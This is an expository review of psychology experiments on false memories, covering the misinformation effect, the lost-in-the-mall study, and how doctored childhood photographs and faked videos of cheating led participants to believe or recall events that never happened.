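# False memories from doctored photos and videos, and what they predict for AI-edited personal media

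## How memory goes wrong and how false memories are planted in the laboratory

A false memory is an experience of remembering an event, or a detail of an event, that did not occur. Some are trivial, such as being sure of having last seen the keys in the kitchen when they were in the living room (an example from the encyclopedia article *False Memories, Psychology of*). Others concern whole episodes of childhood. In the 1970s psychologists began to test how easily a misleading question can change what a witness reports. Their interest grew in the 1990s during a dispute over some psychotherapists who were encouraging patients to search for forgotten memories of abuse. Researchers wanted to know whether such a search could create memories as well as recover them.

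Since 2002, when a team in New Zealand and Canada showed people faked photographs of a childhood balloon ride, researchers have tested how altered photographs and videos affect memory. Their results now bear on what happens when people use generative AI to edit their own family photos, or rely on AI-written summaries or transcripts to judge what happened. The photograph experiments built on an older account of how remembering works and on a procedure for suggesting false childhood events that was in use by the mid-1990s.

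### Remembering as reconstruction

Most memory researchers think remembering is closer to rebuilding an event than to playing back a recording, even though it can feel like playback. A person who recalls an event combines fragments stored at the time with general knowledge, inferences and things learned since, and experiences the result as what happened.

In *Source Monitoring*, Johnson and Mitchell describe two experiments that show how people rebuild memories. In one, from 1981, people waited briefly in an office and later tried to remember what was in it. They tended to remember books, which offices usually contain but this one did not, and to forget a skull that was there. In the other, from 1973, people heard that a man had dropped a delicate glass pitcher on the floor, and many later remembered hearing that he had broken it. Filling gaps this way is usually harmless, since most offices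 have books and most dropped pitchers break. Johnson and Mitchell hold that accurate and inaccurate memories come from the same mechanisms.

### The misinformation effect

If people rebuild an event each time they recall it, then information they meet after the event can end up in the rebuilt version. When the later information is wrong and causes errors, psychologists call the result the misinformation effect. (The term is older than the current use of "misinformation" for false stories on social media, as Ruiz Iglesias, Benett and colleagues (2026), in *False memories to fake news*, show.)

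The best-known demonstration is Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978), *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*. They showed 195 students 30 colour slides of a red Datsun that turns a corner and knocks down a pedestrian. About half the students saw the car stopped at a stop sign, and the rest saw it at a yield sign. All of them then answered 20 questions, including whether another car had passed the Datsun while it was at the stop sign or, in another version, the yield sign. For 100 students, this question mentioned the wrong sign. After spending 20 minutes on an unrelated story, the students saw pairs of slides and chose the one they had seen before. Among students asked about the right sign, 75% chose correctly, compared with 41% of those asked about the wrong sign, which is worse than guessing.

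The students might have remembered the real sign but gone along with the questionnaire. To check, the researchers repeated the experiment with 90 people, told them its purpose at the end, and asked which sign they had seen and which sign the questionnaire had mentioned. Of the 17 people who had received the wrong information and then picked the wrong slide, only two gave the correct account.

That test was small, and a newer one suggests that going along with the suggestion does play some part. Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026), in *The misinformation effect*, repeated the traffic-sign experiment online, using a car accident staged in the video game Grand Theft Auto and misleading statements from supposed fellow witnesses. Misled participants again reported the correct sign less often. The researchers then gave people four answers to choose from and had them bet points on their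 confidence, so they risked losing points if they repeated a suggestion they did not believe. This reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

The timing of the wrong information also matters. In another of the 1978 experiments, people chose correctly 46% of the time when they received it straight after the slides, but only 31.5% of the time when they received it just before the test, up to a week later. The researchers presumed that a weaker memory is easier to alter. If so, memories of early childhood should be easy to alter. In *The history of an idea*, a recent review, Loftus, Sutton and colleagues (2025) add that repeating the wrong information strengthens its effect, and more so when the repetitions take different forms.

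Researchers still don't know what happens to the original memory. The wrong information may overwrite it, block it, or only come to mind more easily. Wiechert and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by presenting the misleading material before the event instead of after it. The effect then disappeared. This counts against the idea that people report whichever version is more active in memory, although the researchers warn that the changed order could itself explain the result.

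There is little doubt that the misinformation effect exists. The meta-analysis *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us* combines 480 studies with 59,079 participants. On average, misinformation lowered accuracy by about three quarters of a standard deviation (g = 0.735), which is between a medium and a large effect by psychology's usual conventions. Results varied so much between studies that the researchers suggest treating the effect as a family of related phenomena. Warning people after they had encountered the misinformation reduced the effect.

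### How people tell memory from imagination

Source monitoring is the judgment, often automatic, of whether a memory came from experience, imagination, a picture or another person. People make this judgment when they wonder whether they took a pill this morning or only thought about taking it. Both the act and the thought can leave a memory, and neither memory is marked with its source.

According to Johnson and Mitchell, people make this judgment from the qualities of what comes to mind. Memories of real events usually contain more sights, sounds and details of time and place than memories of imagined events, which usually contain more traces of the mental effort that went into making them. So a person who remembers the taste of the water and the feel of the packet concludes that they took the tablet. This method is mostly reliable, but it fails because the two kinds of memory overlap. Some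 dreams are more vivid than some waking events, and the memory of taking a tablet this morning is much like the memory of taking one yesterday.

People can also check a memory more slowly against other things they know. Someone who vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party will reject the memory after recalling that Frank was out of town that week. But this checking takes effort, and people tend to do it when a mistake would be serious. Errors are more common when the possible sources of a memory resemble each other, attention is divided, time is short, or a person accepts weak evidence.

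Imagining an event is particularly risky because each attempt can add detail that people take as a sign that they experienced it. Wade and Laney (2008), in *Time to rewrite your autobiography?*, cite a 1998 study in which the more often people imagined an action, the more likely they were to claim wrongly that they had performed it. They also describe a rival explanation, fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that the mind stores an event's surface details separately from its general meaning, or gist. According to this theory, the details fade sooner, and false memories arise when people rely on the gist alone or attach details from one source to another.

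### Three conditions for a false childhood memory

Falsely remembering a whole event takes more than misremembering one detail, such as a traffic sign, of an event that people really saw. In the late 1990s the psychologist Ira Hyman and his colleagues used the idea of source monitoring to set out three conditions for a false childhood memory. The person must first accept that the event could plausibly have happened to them. They must then construct something to remember, usually an image of the scene and a story to go with it, and mistake this for something they experienced.

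In *Individual Differences and the Creation of False Childhood Memories*, Hyman and Billings (1998) asked 66 students about true childhood events that the students' parents had described, and about one invented event. In the invented event, the student was running around at a wedding at age five, bumped into a table and spilled the punch bowl on the bride's parents. The story was credible because it supposedly came from a parent. Interviewers encouraged students who could not remember an event to picture it, and told them it was normal to remember more by the second interview. About a quarter of the students created a false memory.

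Students who had connected the story to something they knew about themselves in the first interview were more likely to do so, as were those who scored higher on a test of vivid imagery. These are correlations, but they fit the second condition, because people who had more material or were better at forming images found it easier to build the scene. Students also recalled 25 of the 57 true events in the second interview that they could not recall at first, and Hyman and Billings could not tell whether the students had recovered those memories or made them up under the same pressure.

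### Lost in the mall

In an implantation study such as the punch-bowl experiment, the experimenter suggests a whole false event from a person's past and asks the person, usually over several interviews, to recall it. *The Formation of False Memories* (Loftus and Pickrell, 1995) describes the experiment on which such studies are modeled. Its false event was getting lost in a shopping mall at about the age of five. Loftus explains in *Creating False Memories* (1997) that she and Pickrell wanted an event that would have been at least mildly traumatic had it happened, but that would not upset people when they were told about it or when they learned it was false.

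An early trial involved a 14-year-old boy, Chris, whose older brother helped to invent the story. Chris wrote about the false event and three true ones every day for five days. A few weeks later, he rated the clarity of the false memory at 8 on a scale of 1 to 11, higher than two of the three true memories. He described the toy store where he got lost and the blue flannel shirt of the man who rescued him. When he was told that one of the four events was false, he picked a true one.

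The main study had 24 participants aged 18 to 53, and ran as follows.

1. An older relative, usually a parent or sibling, supplied three true events from when the participant was four to six. The relative also said where the family used to shop and who went along, and confirmed that the participant had not been lost in a mall at about that age.
2. The researchers wrote a paragraph for each true event and one for the false event. The false paragraph always had the child lost for a long time, crying, helped by an elderly woman and reunited with the family. One participant read that she had run ahead in a K-Mart to queue for a blueberry ICEE, a frozen drink, and had lost her way.
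3. Participants received the four paragraphs by post, with the false one always third. Under each they wrote what they remembered, or that they did not remember it.
4. One to two weeks later an interviewer went through the events, friendly but pressing for detail, and asked for ratings of clarity. Participants then went away to try to remember more.
5. After another one to two weeks there was a second interview, at the end of which the interviewer revealed that one event was false and asked which.

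Participants remembered something about 49 of the 72 true events (68%). Seven of the 24 participants remembered the false event fully or partially when they filled in the booklet. One later changed her mind, and the other six (25%) still remembered it in both interviews. In the booklets, descriptions of the false event averaged 50 words, compared with 138 for true events. On a scale of 1 to 10, the five people with complete ratings rated the clarity of the false memory at 2.8 on average in the first interview and 3.6 in the second, while their ratings for true memories stayed at 6.3.

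At the end, 19 of the 24 participants correctly named the mall story as the false one. Some of them chose it by elimination, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the person had no false memory of the mall. One woman reasoned that the other three events had certainly happened, so the mall story had to be false, and then went on to describe wandering through the dressing rooms.

Loftus and Pickrell claimed only that some people could be misled in this way, not how many, and a study of 24 people can support little more than that. An obvious objection was that most children do get lost at some point, so participants may have been recalling a real occasion. The researchers replied that participants had to remember a particular place, particular companions and an elderly rescuer, although scraps of real experience probably contributed. Critics raised this objection again, and also questioned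 the scoring, after later researchers repeated the study. Suggesting an event that could not have happened avoids part of this problem. In a 2002 experiment that Loftus and colleagues cite in their 2025 history, 16% of participants who had seen a doctored Disney flyer remembered shaking hands at Disneyland with Bugs Bunny, who is a Warner Bros. character.

### Belief, partial memory and clear memory

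The six of 24 participants remembered the event "fully or partially", and the partial memories included speculation about how and when it might have happened. Some of the six may therefore have accepted the story without remembering anything. People can believe an event happened without remembering it, as most do about being born in a certain town. Three invented answers to the mall story illustrate the differences.

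- **False belief:** "If my mother says I got lost, I'm sure I did. I don't remember it at all." The person accepts the event and has no experience of remembering it.
- **Partial false memory:** "It was probably the mall near my aunt's. I can picture a fountain, and I would have been frightened, but I don't know that I'm remembering it." The person elaborates on the event without claiming to remember it.
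- **Clear false memory:** "I remember the woman taking my hand. She had a green coat, and I wouldn't tell her my name." The person claims to remember the event itself and adds details that the suggestion did not contain.

Not all studies separate false memory from false belief in the same way. Wade and Laney, for instance, describe partial false memories as cases in which people merely accept the event or speculate about it, which includes what this report calls false belief.

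What counts as a false memory has a large effect on the reported rate. *True Photographs and False Memories* (Lindsay, Hagen and colleagues, 2004) reviewed eight experiments, all published by 1999, in which relatives had supplied the true events. Scorers had credited 116 of 374 people (31%) with some kind of false memory, so the average known in 2002 was about 30%. Where scorers had separated partial from clear memories, counting only the clear ones cut the rate by about half. Rates in single conditions ranged from 0% to 56%, which researchers attributed to differences in how plausible the event was, how much guided imagery people did (picturing the event in detail on instruction) and how long the interviews lasted.

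| Participants | Partial and clear | Clear only |
|---|---|---|
| 208 people in the earlier studies that made the distinction | 37% | 20% |
| Porter and colleagues, 1999 (the highest earlier rate) | 56% | 26% |
| Lindsay and colleagues, 2004, group given a story and no photograph | 45.5% | 22.7% |

Scorers can judge a memory only by what the participant says, and a participant might claim a memory to please the interviewer. Wade and Laney think this cannot be the main explanation. Participants are often surprised to learn that the event was false. In one experiment, researchers suggested to participants that they had loved asparagus as children, and misled them about the study's purpose. Only 8% of participants guessed the real purpose, but 40% of those who received the suggestion still produced false memories. However, that experiment did not use repeated interviews about a family story,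 so it is indirect evidence about studies that did.

Participants' own ratings give some support to the stricter count. Lindsay and colleagues suggested a fictitious school prank to participants and asked how much they felt they were remembering it, how much it felt like reliving it, and how confident they were that it had happened. Scorers judged that 21 people had memories of the prank, eight had images but no memories, and 16 had neither. The eight with only images gave ratings closer to those of the 16 than to those of the 21, and the researchers concluded that images alone should not count as a false memory. The 21 rated the prank about as highly as the true events from their later school years.

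## The balloon photograph and what a picture adds to a story, 2002–2010

In the implantation studies of the 1990s, researchers presented the false event to participants as a story, usually one supposedly told by a relative. Kimberley Wade and Maryanne Garry in New Zealand, working with Don Read and Stephen Lindsay in Canada, replaced the story with a faked photograph and published the results in 2002. By then home computers often came with image-editing software, and camera shops would remove a former spouse from a family reunion picture, but nobody had tested how such pictures affect memory.

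The researchers had reasons to expect a strong effect. People tend to treat a photograph as proof that something happened, so they should readily accept the event as plausible, the first of Hyman's three conditions. A photograph also supplies much of the scene, and earlier research had found that people are more likely to mistake a mental image for a real experience when it comes to mind easily. But a doctored photograph also contains many details, any of which could reveal that it was faked. A participant might recognize the picture of their father from another snapshot.

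### Twenty people and a balloon ride

The participants were 20 students aged 18 to 28. A relative of each student secretly supplied photographs of the student at ages four to eight and confirmed that the student had never been up in a hot-air balloon. The researchers left three of the photographs, which showed events such as birthday parties and family holidays, unaltered. For the fourth, they used Photoshop to paste the child and at least one family member from other pictures into the basket of a balloon. They chose a balloon ride because any child in New Zealand could have taken one, yet it was unusual enough for relatives to be sure that this child had not.

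Wade interviewed each student three times over 7 to 16 days. She told them she was studying how and why people reminisce about childhood, showed them the photographs one at a time and asked for everything they could remember. Few could say anything about the balloon. Wade reassured the rest that many people can't recall childhood events at first, and gave them a few minutes to concentrate. If that didn't help, she used guided imagery, asking them to close their eyes, picture themselves back in the balloon, and think about the weather, who was with them and what they could see over the side of the basket.

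Participants then took a copy of the photographs home and spent a few minutes each night trying to recall the events they had forgotten. The second interview, three to seven days later, was short and repeated the imagery exercise. The last interview, after a similar gap, followed the same procedure as the first.

Five scorers, including Wade and Garry, classified what the students said about the balloon. To count as a clear false memory, a student's account had to include details that the picture did not show. The scorers agreed on 85% of cases and put the rest in the more cautious category.

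| Scorers' category | First interview | Last interview | Mean confidence that the ride happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear false memory | 1 | 4 | 66.7% |
| Partial false memory | 6 | 6 | 25% |
| Trying to recall | 3 | 5 | 20% |
| No memory | 10 | 5 | 0% |

By the last interview, half the students had some kind of false memory, but only four had a clear one. Popular accounts tend to give just the larger figure. For example, *Photoshop Your Past*, a news item from the Association for Psychological Science, reported that "fully half" of the participants remembered the ride.

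The memories grew over about two weeks. One student with a clear memory first reported "no memory whatsoever". By the last interview, this student was fairly certain that the ride had taken place at a local school, where people could pay about $10 to go up some 20 metres, and that their mother had taken the photograph from the ground. A student with a partial memory tried to judge where it came from, a process called source monitoring, but did not reach a conclusion. "I sort of think I remember being up in it," this student told Wade, but added that it might only be the result of thinking about it.

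The confidence ratings suggest that clear and partial memories were quite different. Students' confidence averaged 90.8% for true events they remembered and 41.7% for true events they did not remember at all. The six with partial memories of the balloon ride averaged 25%, lower than the figure for forgotten true events, so it is doubtful that most of them even believed the ride had happened.

Wade and her colleagues also divided the students' reports into clauses and checked which ones contained information visible in the picture. On average, fewer than 30% did, for both true and false events. Most of what students added about the balloon ride concerned the setting, such as where and when it had happened, although by the last interview they talked more about their feelings. The picture seems to have worked mainly as evidence that the ride had happened. In the first interview, students often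 said that it must have, because there was a photograph. They then supplied the details themselves, from imagination and perhaps from other real experiences.

### What 20 people can show

With only 20 people in the experiment, the exact 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 27% to 73% for the 10 people and about 6% to 44% for the four with clear memories. The earlier story studies averaged about 30%, which is within the first interval, so the experiment gives no good reason to think that photographs are more powerful than stories. The rate of clear memories was 20%, the same as in the earlier studies that counted them separately.

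The larger problem is the lack of a comparison group. Every student saw the faked photograph, and every student who could not recall the ride did the imagery exercise, so the experiment cannot show how many would have "remembered" a balloon ride after imagining one without a picture, or after seeing the picture without being coached. In the first interview, no student reported a memory on first seeing the photograph, and all seven false memories came after further encouragement.

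Other studies suggest that the imagery mattered a good deal. In *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, Brewin and Andrews (2016) reviewed the implantation studies and found that, on average, 46.3% of participants had some kind of false recollection in studies that used guided imagery, compared with 26.8% in studies that did not. The studies differ in many other ways, but Hyman and Pentland (1996) compared the two methods directly and also found more false recollections with imagery. In their experiment, 36% of students who used guided imagery produced some recollection of spilling a punch bowl, compared with 12% of those asked to think about the event.

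Lauren French and colleagues, from the same New Zealand laboratory, used the balloon ride without any imagery instructions. They gave pairs of adult siblings a mixture of faked photographs and false descriptions over the internet. According to Brewin and Andrews, 24% of the 58 participants reported some recollection, but only 5% did when reports of mere mental images were excluded. After the siblings discussed the events with each other online, the false memories became less common. In early results described in an APS convention report, the rate fell from 29% to 14%. Wade and Laney suggest that siblings who doubted the ride made the others think harder about where their memories had come from.

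The balloon study had no written description, but an interviewer asked students to picture the ride and gave them two weeks of practice. Wade and Laney therefore claimed too much when they wrote in 2008 that a doctored photograph without a description is enough to produce entirely false memories. The 2002 researchers were more careful, acknowledging that they did not know whether photographs worked better than stories and calling for a direct comparison.

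### A genuine photograph with a false story

Lindsay and colleagues made the first proper comparison in 2004, though with genuine photographs instead of doctored ones. They pointed out that people rarely came across faked photographs of themselves doing things they had never done, but did look through family albums, sometimes on a therapist's advice. They therefore wanted to know whether a genuine photograph could help create a false memory when someone was also suggesting one.

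Their false event was the school prank mentioned earlier. The 45 students heard a story, supposedly from a parent, about taking the toy Slime to school in first or second grade and slipping it into the teacher's desk with a friend. In the story, the student's real teacher, identified by name, made the two children sit facing a wall for half an hour. All the students used guided imagery, took the story home and tried to remember the prank for a week, with a telephone call on the fourth day to encourage them. The researchers also gave 23 of them, chosen at random, their class photograph from that year, which showed the teacher and the other children but no Slime.

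Scorers who did not know which students had received a photograph judged that 65.2% of the photograph group remembered the prank by the end of the week, compared with 22.7% of the others. These percentages imply that 20 people had memories, one fewer than in the analysis of the students' own ratings, but this makes little difference. Because the groups were small, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 65 percentage points. Even a 15-point gap would be a substantial effect for a picture that contained no evidence of the event.

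Including the students who had images but no memories raises the rates to 78.2% and 45.5%, the figures used in the APS news item. This broader count narrows the gap, which makes the photograph look less influential. Most of the students who formed images with a class photograph also claimed a memory, while only half of those who formed images without one did.

The photograph group was also more confident that the prank had happened, with an average rating of 3.59 on a scale of 1 to 7, compared with 2.36 in the other group. When the experimenter revealed that one of the events was false, nearly everyone picked the prank, perhaps because the experimenter had spent most of the time on it. Many still expressed surprise, and one student said, "No way! I remember it!"

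At the end of the first session, the difference between the groups was too small to rule out chance. It became clear only after the students had spent a week with the photograph. The two groups reported working on the memory about equally often (6.0 and 5.7 times), so having a photograph to look at does not seem to have made students practise more.

Lindsay and colleagues suggested three other ways the photograph could have helped. It may have made the story seem more authoritative, even though it did not show the prank. It may also have given students something to speculate about, such as which classmate had been the accomplice. Or students may have blended real details, like the teacher's face, with imagined ones, making the result seem more like a memory. The experiment could not separate these possibilities.

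Words can also help produce false memories. In 2007 Desjardins and Scoboria used the Slime story with 44 students, varying its details. Brewin and Andrews report that 68% of the students had some false recollection when the story included personally relevant details, compared with 36% when it did not. So the class photograph may have been effective partly because it was personal, and a story with enough personal detail might have a similar effect.

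### Photographs and children

A class photograph shows only the surroundings of a supposed event. *A photo, a suggestion, a false memory* (Strange, Hayne and Garry, 2008) tested whether it matters if people see themselves in the event itself. Ten-year-olds were interviewed three times about three true photographs and one false one. Half the children saw themselves and their family in a hot-air balloon, and half saw only the balloon. The children who saw themselves developed more false memories. Because both groups saw a balloon and had the same number of interviews, this study provides better evidence than the 2002 one that the faked part of the picture has an effect. But among the children who developed a false memory, those in the two groups were equally confident in it.

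In a 2006 study, Strange, Sutherland and Garry also tested whether children would accept that an unlikely event had happened to them. They made photographs that showed each child in a balloon and having tea with Prince Charles. Six-year-olds saw themselves at age two, and 10-year-olds saw themselves at either two or six. A child counted as having a false memory only if they were quite sure the event had happened and described it in detail.

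As APS reported from Strange's conference talk, the six-year-olds were more than twice as likely as the 10-year-olds to form false memories. The six-year-olds saw themselves at two, as did some of the 10-year-olds. The other 10-year-olds saw themselves at six, so the supposed event was four years in the past, as it was for the six-year-olds. The 10-year-olds' results did not depend on how recent the event was, so the children's present age seems to have mattered, rather than their age at the time of the event.

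The children were also as likely to believe they had had tea with the prince as to believe they had taken the balloon ride. A photograph may make almost anything plausible to a child, but the study can't confirm that the photograph was responsible, because every child saw one. In a later chapter, Wade, Nightingale and Colloff accept that children can form "wildly implausible" false memories with the help of doctored photographs.

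Adults may be more sensitive to when the event supposedly happened. In a 2008 experiment included in Brewin and Andrews's review, researchers told 105 young adults that they had taken a balloon ride at age 2 or age 10. Of those given the earlier age, 38% developed some false recollection, compared with 19% of those given the later age. People expect to have forgotten most of what happened when they were 2, so having no memory of the ride would be only weak evidence that it never happened.

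### A picture against 45 words

In 2005, Garry and Wade directly compared a faked photograph with a story. They showed some of their 44 adult participants a faked balloon photograph and gave the others a description of about 45 words, which included the name of their home town. According to the description, they had gone up in a balloon with a particular relative when they were about six to eight, and had stayed close to the ground because the ropes were still attached. Over a week, all the participants used guided imagery to try to remember this event and three true ones.

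The description produced more false memories than the photograph. The table gives the rates from this experiment and from a later one in which participants received both the photograph and the description. The rates come from Brewin and Andrews, who estimated all but the 50% and the 82% from published graphs.

| Experiment | What participants received | Images or memories | Memories only |
|---|---|---|---|
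| Garry and Wade, 2005 | Faked photograph | 50% | 29% |
| Garry and Wade, 2005 | Short description | 82% | 41% |
| Wade and colleagues, 2010 | Photograph, then description | 41% | 10% |
| Wade and colleagues, 2010 | Description, then photograph | 67% | 23% |

Garry and Wade explained their result by fluency, the ease with which the mind processes something. People often take this ease as a sign that they have encountered the thing before. Someone who reads about a balloon ride can imagine it in a park they know, with their father as they remember him, so the scene comes easily and feels familiar. A photograph leaves less room for this because it already shows what the balloon looked like and who was in it. Garry and Gerrie took up the idea in their 2005 review, *When Photographs Create False Memories*, suggesting that photographs might sometimes constrain the imagination.

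The explanation is reasonable, but the result it explains is less solid than the 82% suggests. If the two groups were the same size, they differed by seven people in images or memories combined, and by about three in memories alone. The participants' own ratings also differed little. Asked how far they remembered the ride, as opposed to just knowing about it, those who had read the description averaged 1.64 on a scale of 1 to 7 and those who had seen the photograph averaged 1.36, both close to the bottom of the scale.

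In *Anchoring effects in the development of false childhood memories*, Wade, Garry and colleagues next gave people both photographs and descriptions, and varied the order. Their 53 participants, in New Zealand and Britain, looked at either four photographs or four descriptions in the first interview, and at the other set in the second, three or four days later. In the last interview, a week after the first, they recalled the events without either set.

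The researchers saw reasons to expect more false memories from either order. Research on anchoring shows that people give more weight to what they learn first and interpret later information in its light. If a description is better than a photograph at starting a false memory, people who read the description first should be more likely to form one. But these people will imagine a balloon of their own, and then see a different one in the photograph. Noticing the mismatch could make them realize that they had invented the memory. If so, reading the description first should make a false memory less likely.

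People who read the description first were more likely to report images or memories by the end than people who saw the photograph first, and they believed more strongly that they had taken the ride. Even among participants with no images or memories, belief averaged 3.4 on a scale of 1 to 5 for those who read the description first, compared with 2.5 for those who saw the photograph first. Belief was much more common than memory in both groups. Scorers judged that 83% of all participants believed, moderately or strongly, that they had taken the ride.

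As expected, 13 of the 27 people who read the description first noticed that the photograph conflicted with what they had imagined. One said of the basket, "There are heaps of people in there! I don't remember that." None of the 26 who began with the photograph reported a conflict. Yet scorers judged that six of the 13 remembered the ride and that three more had images of it. Wade and colleagues suspected that people who already believed in the ride looked for details that fitted it and discounted the others. But a photograph can contradict only what a person has already imagined in some detail, so the people who noticed a conflict may simply have been those already closest to forming a memory.

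The first interview of this experiment again tested words against pictures, because each person had so far received only a description or a photograph. Unlike in 2005, the description did not do better than the photograph. People who read it speculated somewhat more about where the ride took place, who was there and how they had felt (4.0 details on average, compared with 2.5), but that difference could be due to chance. Wade and colleagues offered two possible reasons why the 2005 result did not recur. Their description left out the home town, which made it less personal. Also, each booklet in 2005 had mixed photographs with descriptions, which may have made the descriptions seem especially easy to take in by comparison.

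Again, nobody reported anything false about the ride in the first interview until they had done the imagery exercise. As in 2002, people took few details directly from what the researchers gave them. On average, they repeated less than half a detail from the source they saw first, and even less from the second.

The experiment also did not show whether the second source added anything. Wade and colleagues noted that testing this would require groups that received two descriptions or two photographs, and the experiment had neither. By 2010 there was therefore no good evidence that a faked photograph produces false memories more effectively than a few sentences do. The best evidence that a picture adds to a story still came from the class photographs of 2004, which were genuine and did not show the event. It was also unclear whether a picture matters more as proof that something happened or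 as material for imagining it, and researchers had begun to test this with faked video.

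## Fake video of things people had just done or seen, 2009–2010

The balloon ride and the school prank had supposedly happened in childhood, so not remembering them was weak evidence that they hadn't happened. Kimberley Wade, by then at the University of Warwick, and Robert Nash tested memories that should have been much harder to distort. They filmed people doing a task in the laboratory, altered the film, and showed it to the same people a few hours or days later.

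There were good reasons to expect people to trust their own memories over fake video. Recent memories are usually full of detail, so someone accused of doing something that morning should notice that they can't recall it and conclude that they didn't do it. Students also knew that people could fake images. Nash and Wade (2008), in *Innocent But Proven Guilty*, asked 66 volunteers to list photo- and video-editing programs. Three quarters named at least one, and half had edited digital media themselves. With the new method, the researchers had unedited film of what each participant had done, which was more reliable than the relative's word they had relied on for the balloon ride.

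### Doctored video with and without imagination

The 2002 balloon study had combined a fake picture with guided imagery. Nash, Wade and Lindsay (2009), in *Digitally manipulating memory*, separated the two. Participants first watched and copied simple actions. Each participant then saw doctored videos suggesting that they had performed some actions they had not, imagined performing others, and did both for a third set.

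Participants took a memory test two weeks later. Either a doctored video or imagination alone was often enough to distort what they believed or remembered. When people had both seen and imagined an action, the combined effect was at least the sum of the two separate effects, and may have been greater.

So a fake image can distort memory even when nobody tells the person to imagine the event. But these actions were small and ordinary, and copying one after another leaves people with many similar memories, which are easy to mix up. Most people have nothing in their past that they could confuse with a balloon ride in the same way.

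### A faked video of cheating

Nash and Wade tested whether a video could convince people that they had done something wrong, a more serious matter than whether they had performed a simple action two weeks earlier. Their paper, published online in 2008 and in print in 2009, built on a 1996 experiment by the psychologists Kassin and Kiechel. In that experiment, people took a reaction-time test on a computer after being warned that pressing the ALT key would crash it. The computer crashed anyway, and the experimenters accused them of pressing the key. When the test was fast and a supposed witness backed up the accusation, everyone confessed, and 65% later told someone else that they had pressed the key by mistake.

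Those people had seen the computer crash, so they knew something had gone wrong. Nash and Wade removed this clue. Thirty Warwick students came to the laboratory one at a time for what they thought was a gambling study. Each had a pile of fake money, and a second pile served as the bank. The students bet on 15 multiple-choice general-knowledge questions. After a correct answer, a green tick appeared on the screen and the student took money from the bank. After a wrong answer, a red cross appeared and the student had to pay money back. A camera filmed the whole task, which took about 15 minutes.

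After the student left, the researchers chose 10 to 20 seconds of film in which the student answered correctly and collected the winnings. They replaced the green tick on the monitor with a red cross. The student's movements were genuine, but they now seemed to be taking money they owed.

Two or three hours later, the student came back expecting to gamble again. Instead, the experimenter said that the video showed the student wrongly taking money, and that this had ruined the data for both the student and the next participant. Half the students, chosen at random, then watched the fake clip, while the others only heard that it existed. The experimenter asked all of them to sign a handwritten confession. If a student refused, the experimenter asked a second time.

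The students then went to a waiting room, where an assistant posing as another participant got them talking about what had happened. The researchers secretly recorded these conversations, and scorers classified the transcripts without knowing who had seen the video. They counted students who spoke of the act as a fact ("I took money when I was supposed to give it back") as fully believing it, and those who only thought they might have done it as partly believing it.

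Taking money wrongly once is an easy mistake to make, especially for students who got 10 of the 15 questions wrong on average. So in a second experiment, Nash and Wade accused 30 new students of doing it three times, and faked three parts of the film. They had already asked 20 volunteers to rate, on a scale of 1 to 7, how plausible it was that they themselves could take money wrongly without remembering it. The average rating was 3.30 for one occasion and 1.75 for three.

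The table gives the number of students in each group of 15.

| | One occasion: told of video | One occasion: saw video | Three occasions: told of video | Three occasions: saw video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed at first request | 11 | 15 | 12 | 14 |
| Signed at second request | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Fully believed they did it | 9 | 10 | 2 | 11 |
| Partly believed it | 1 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Did not believe it | 5 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
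| Speculated about or described how it happened | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 |

The confessions are a poor guide to what the students believed, because all but two of the 60 signed. Students who signed gave up a £6 payment, but anyone who refused would have to meet the professor in charge, who would probably withhold the money anyway. In the first experiment, everyone who saw the video signed at the first request, compared with 73% of those who only heard about it. With such small groups, that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

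The waiting-room conversations are better evidence, since the students thought they were talking to someone with no part in the study. In the first experiment, similar shares of the two groups fully believed the accusation (67% and 60%). But everyone who saw the video believed it at least partly, while a third of those who only heard about the video did not believe it at all. In the second experiment, 73% of those who saw the video fully believed the accusation, compared with 13% of those who only heard about it. When partial believers were included, the gap was small enough to be chance.

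Both experiments suggest that seeing the video made people more likely to believe the accusation, but the results differ on whether it created new believers or made hesitant ones certain. Scorers separated partial from full belief by how a student phrased things in a short conversation. They agreed on about four cases in five and used the more cautious category for the rest. Groups of 15 are too small to settle the question.

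The design also lacked a group that was accused without any mention of a video, so Nash and Wade could not say how much of the belief came from the accusation alone. Many of the students who had only heard about the video said afterwards that they would not have believed the experimenter if no video had been mentioned. Even so, the comparison measures only the added effect of seeing false evidence instead of hearing about it.

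Most of the students who accepted their guilt believed they had done it but did not remember doing it. When the assistant asked one student about remembering the act, the student replied, "No, but I've looked at the video, and it's kind of quite clear." Only three of the 60 students explained how the act had happened as if they knew, and all three had seen the video. One said it had been confusing because the bank was close to the student's own money. Nash and Wade suspected that more students would have developed false memories if they had spent longer imagining the act, but for ethical reasons the researchers did not leave anyone to dwell on it.

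The students could also accept the charge without admitting dishonesty, because they could have taken the money through inattention. Nash and Wade acknowledge that this is very different from most crimes. The experiments show that a video can persuade people they made a careless mistake, but not that it can persuade them they stole.

Edited video of a person's own behaviour has also been used for a gentler purpose. In 2002, Kehle and colleagues showed some children with severe emotional disturbance videos of themselves with all the disruptive behaviour cut out, and the children became less disruptive. Kehle and colleagues suggested that the videos had changed the children's beliefs about how they normally behaved, and perhaps their memories. Nash and Wade considered their own results preliminary support for this idea, but those results came from students who believed a false accusation, so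 they are only indirect evidence about what the children remembered.

### Why evidence can outweigh a missing memory

A person who remembers doing nothing wrong has some evidence of innocence. To explain why the students gave it so little weight, Nash and Wade used a metacognitive model, meaning one about what people think about their own memory, by the psychologists Giuliana Mazzoni and Irving Kirsch. Mazzoni and Kirsch (2002) begin *Autobiographical memories and beliefs* by describing how they returned a rented car and tried to remember whose credit card the company had imprinted. They argue that people decide whether a false event happened in the same way they answer such questions about real events.

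As Nash and Wade apply the model, people told they did something they don't remember will reject the suggestion if they think they would certainly remember such an event, because they take the missing memory as proof that it didn't happen. If they think they could have forgotten it, or if something has made them doubt their memory, they look for other evidence, such as another person's word or a film, and may come to believe in the event without remembering it.

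Believing that an event happened can also lead to a false memory of it. Mazzoni and Kirsch proposed that when an event seems likely to have happened, people may become less strict about what they count as a memory of it. They may then accept a faint mental picture that they would normally dismiss as imagination.

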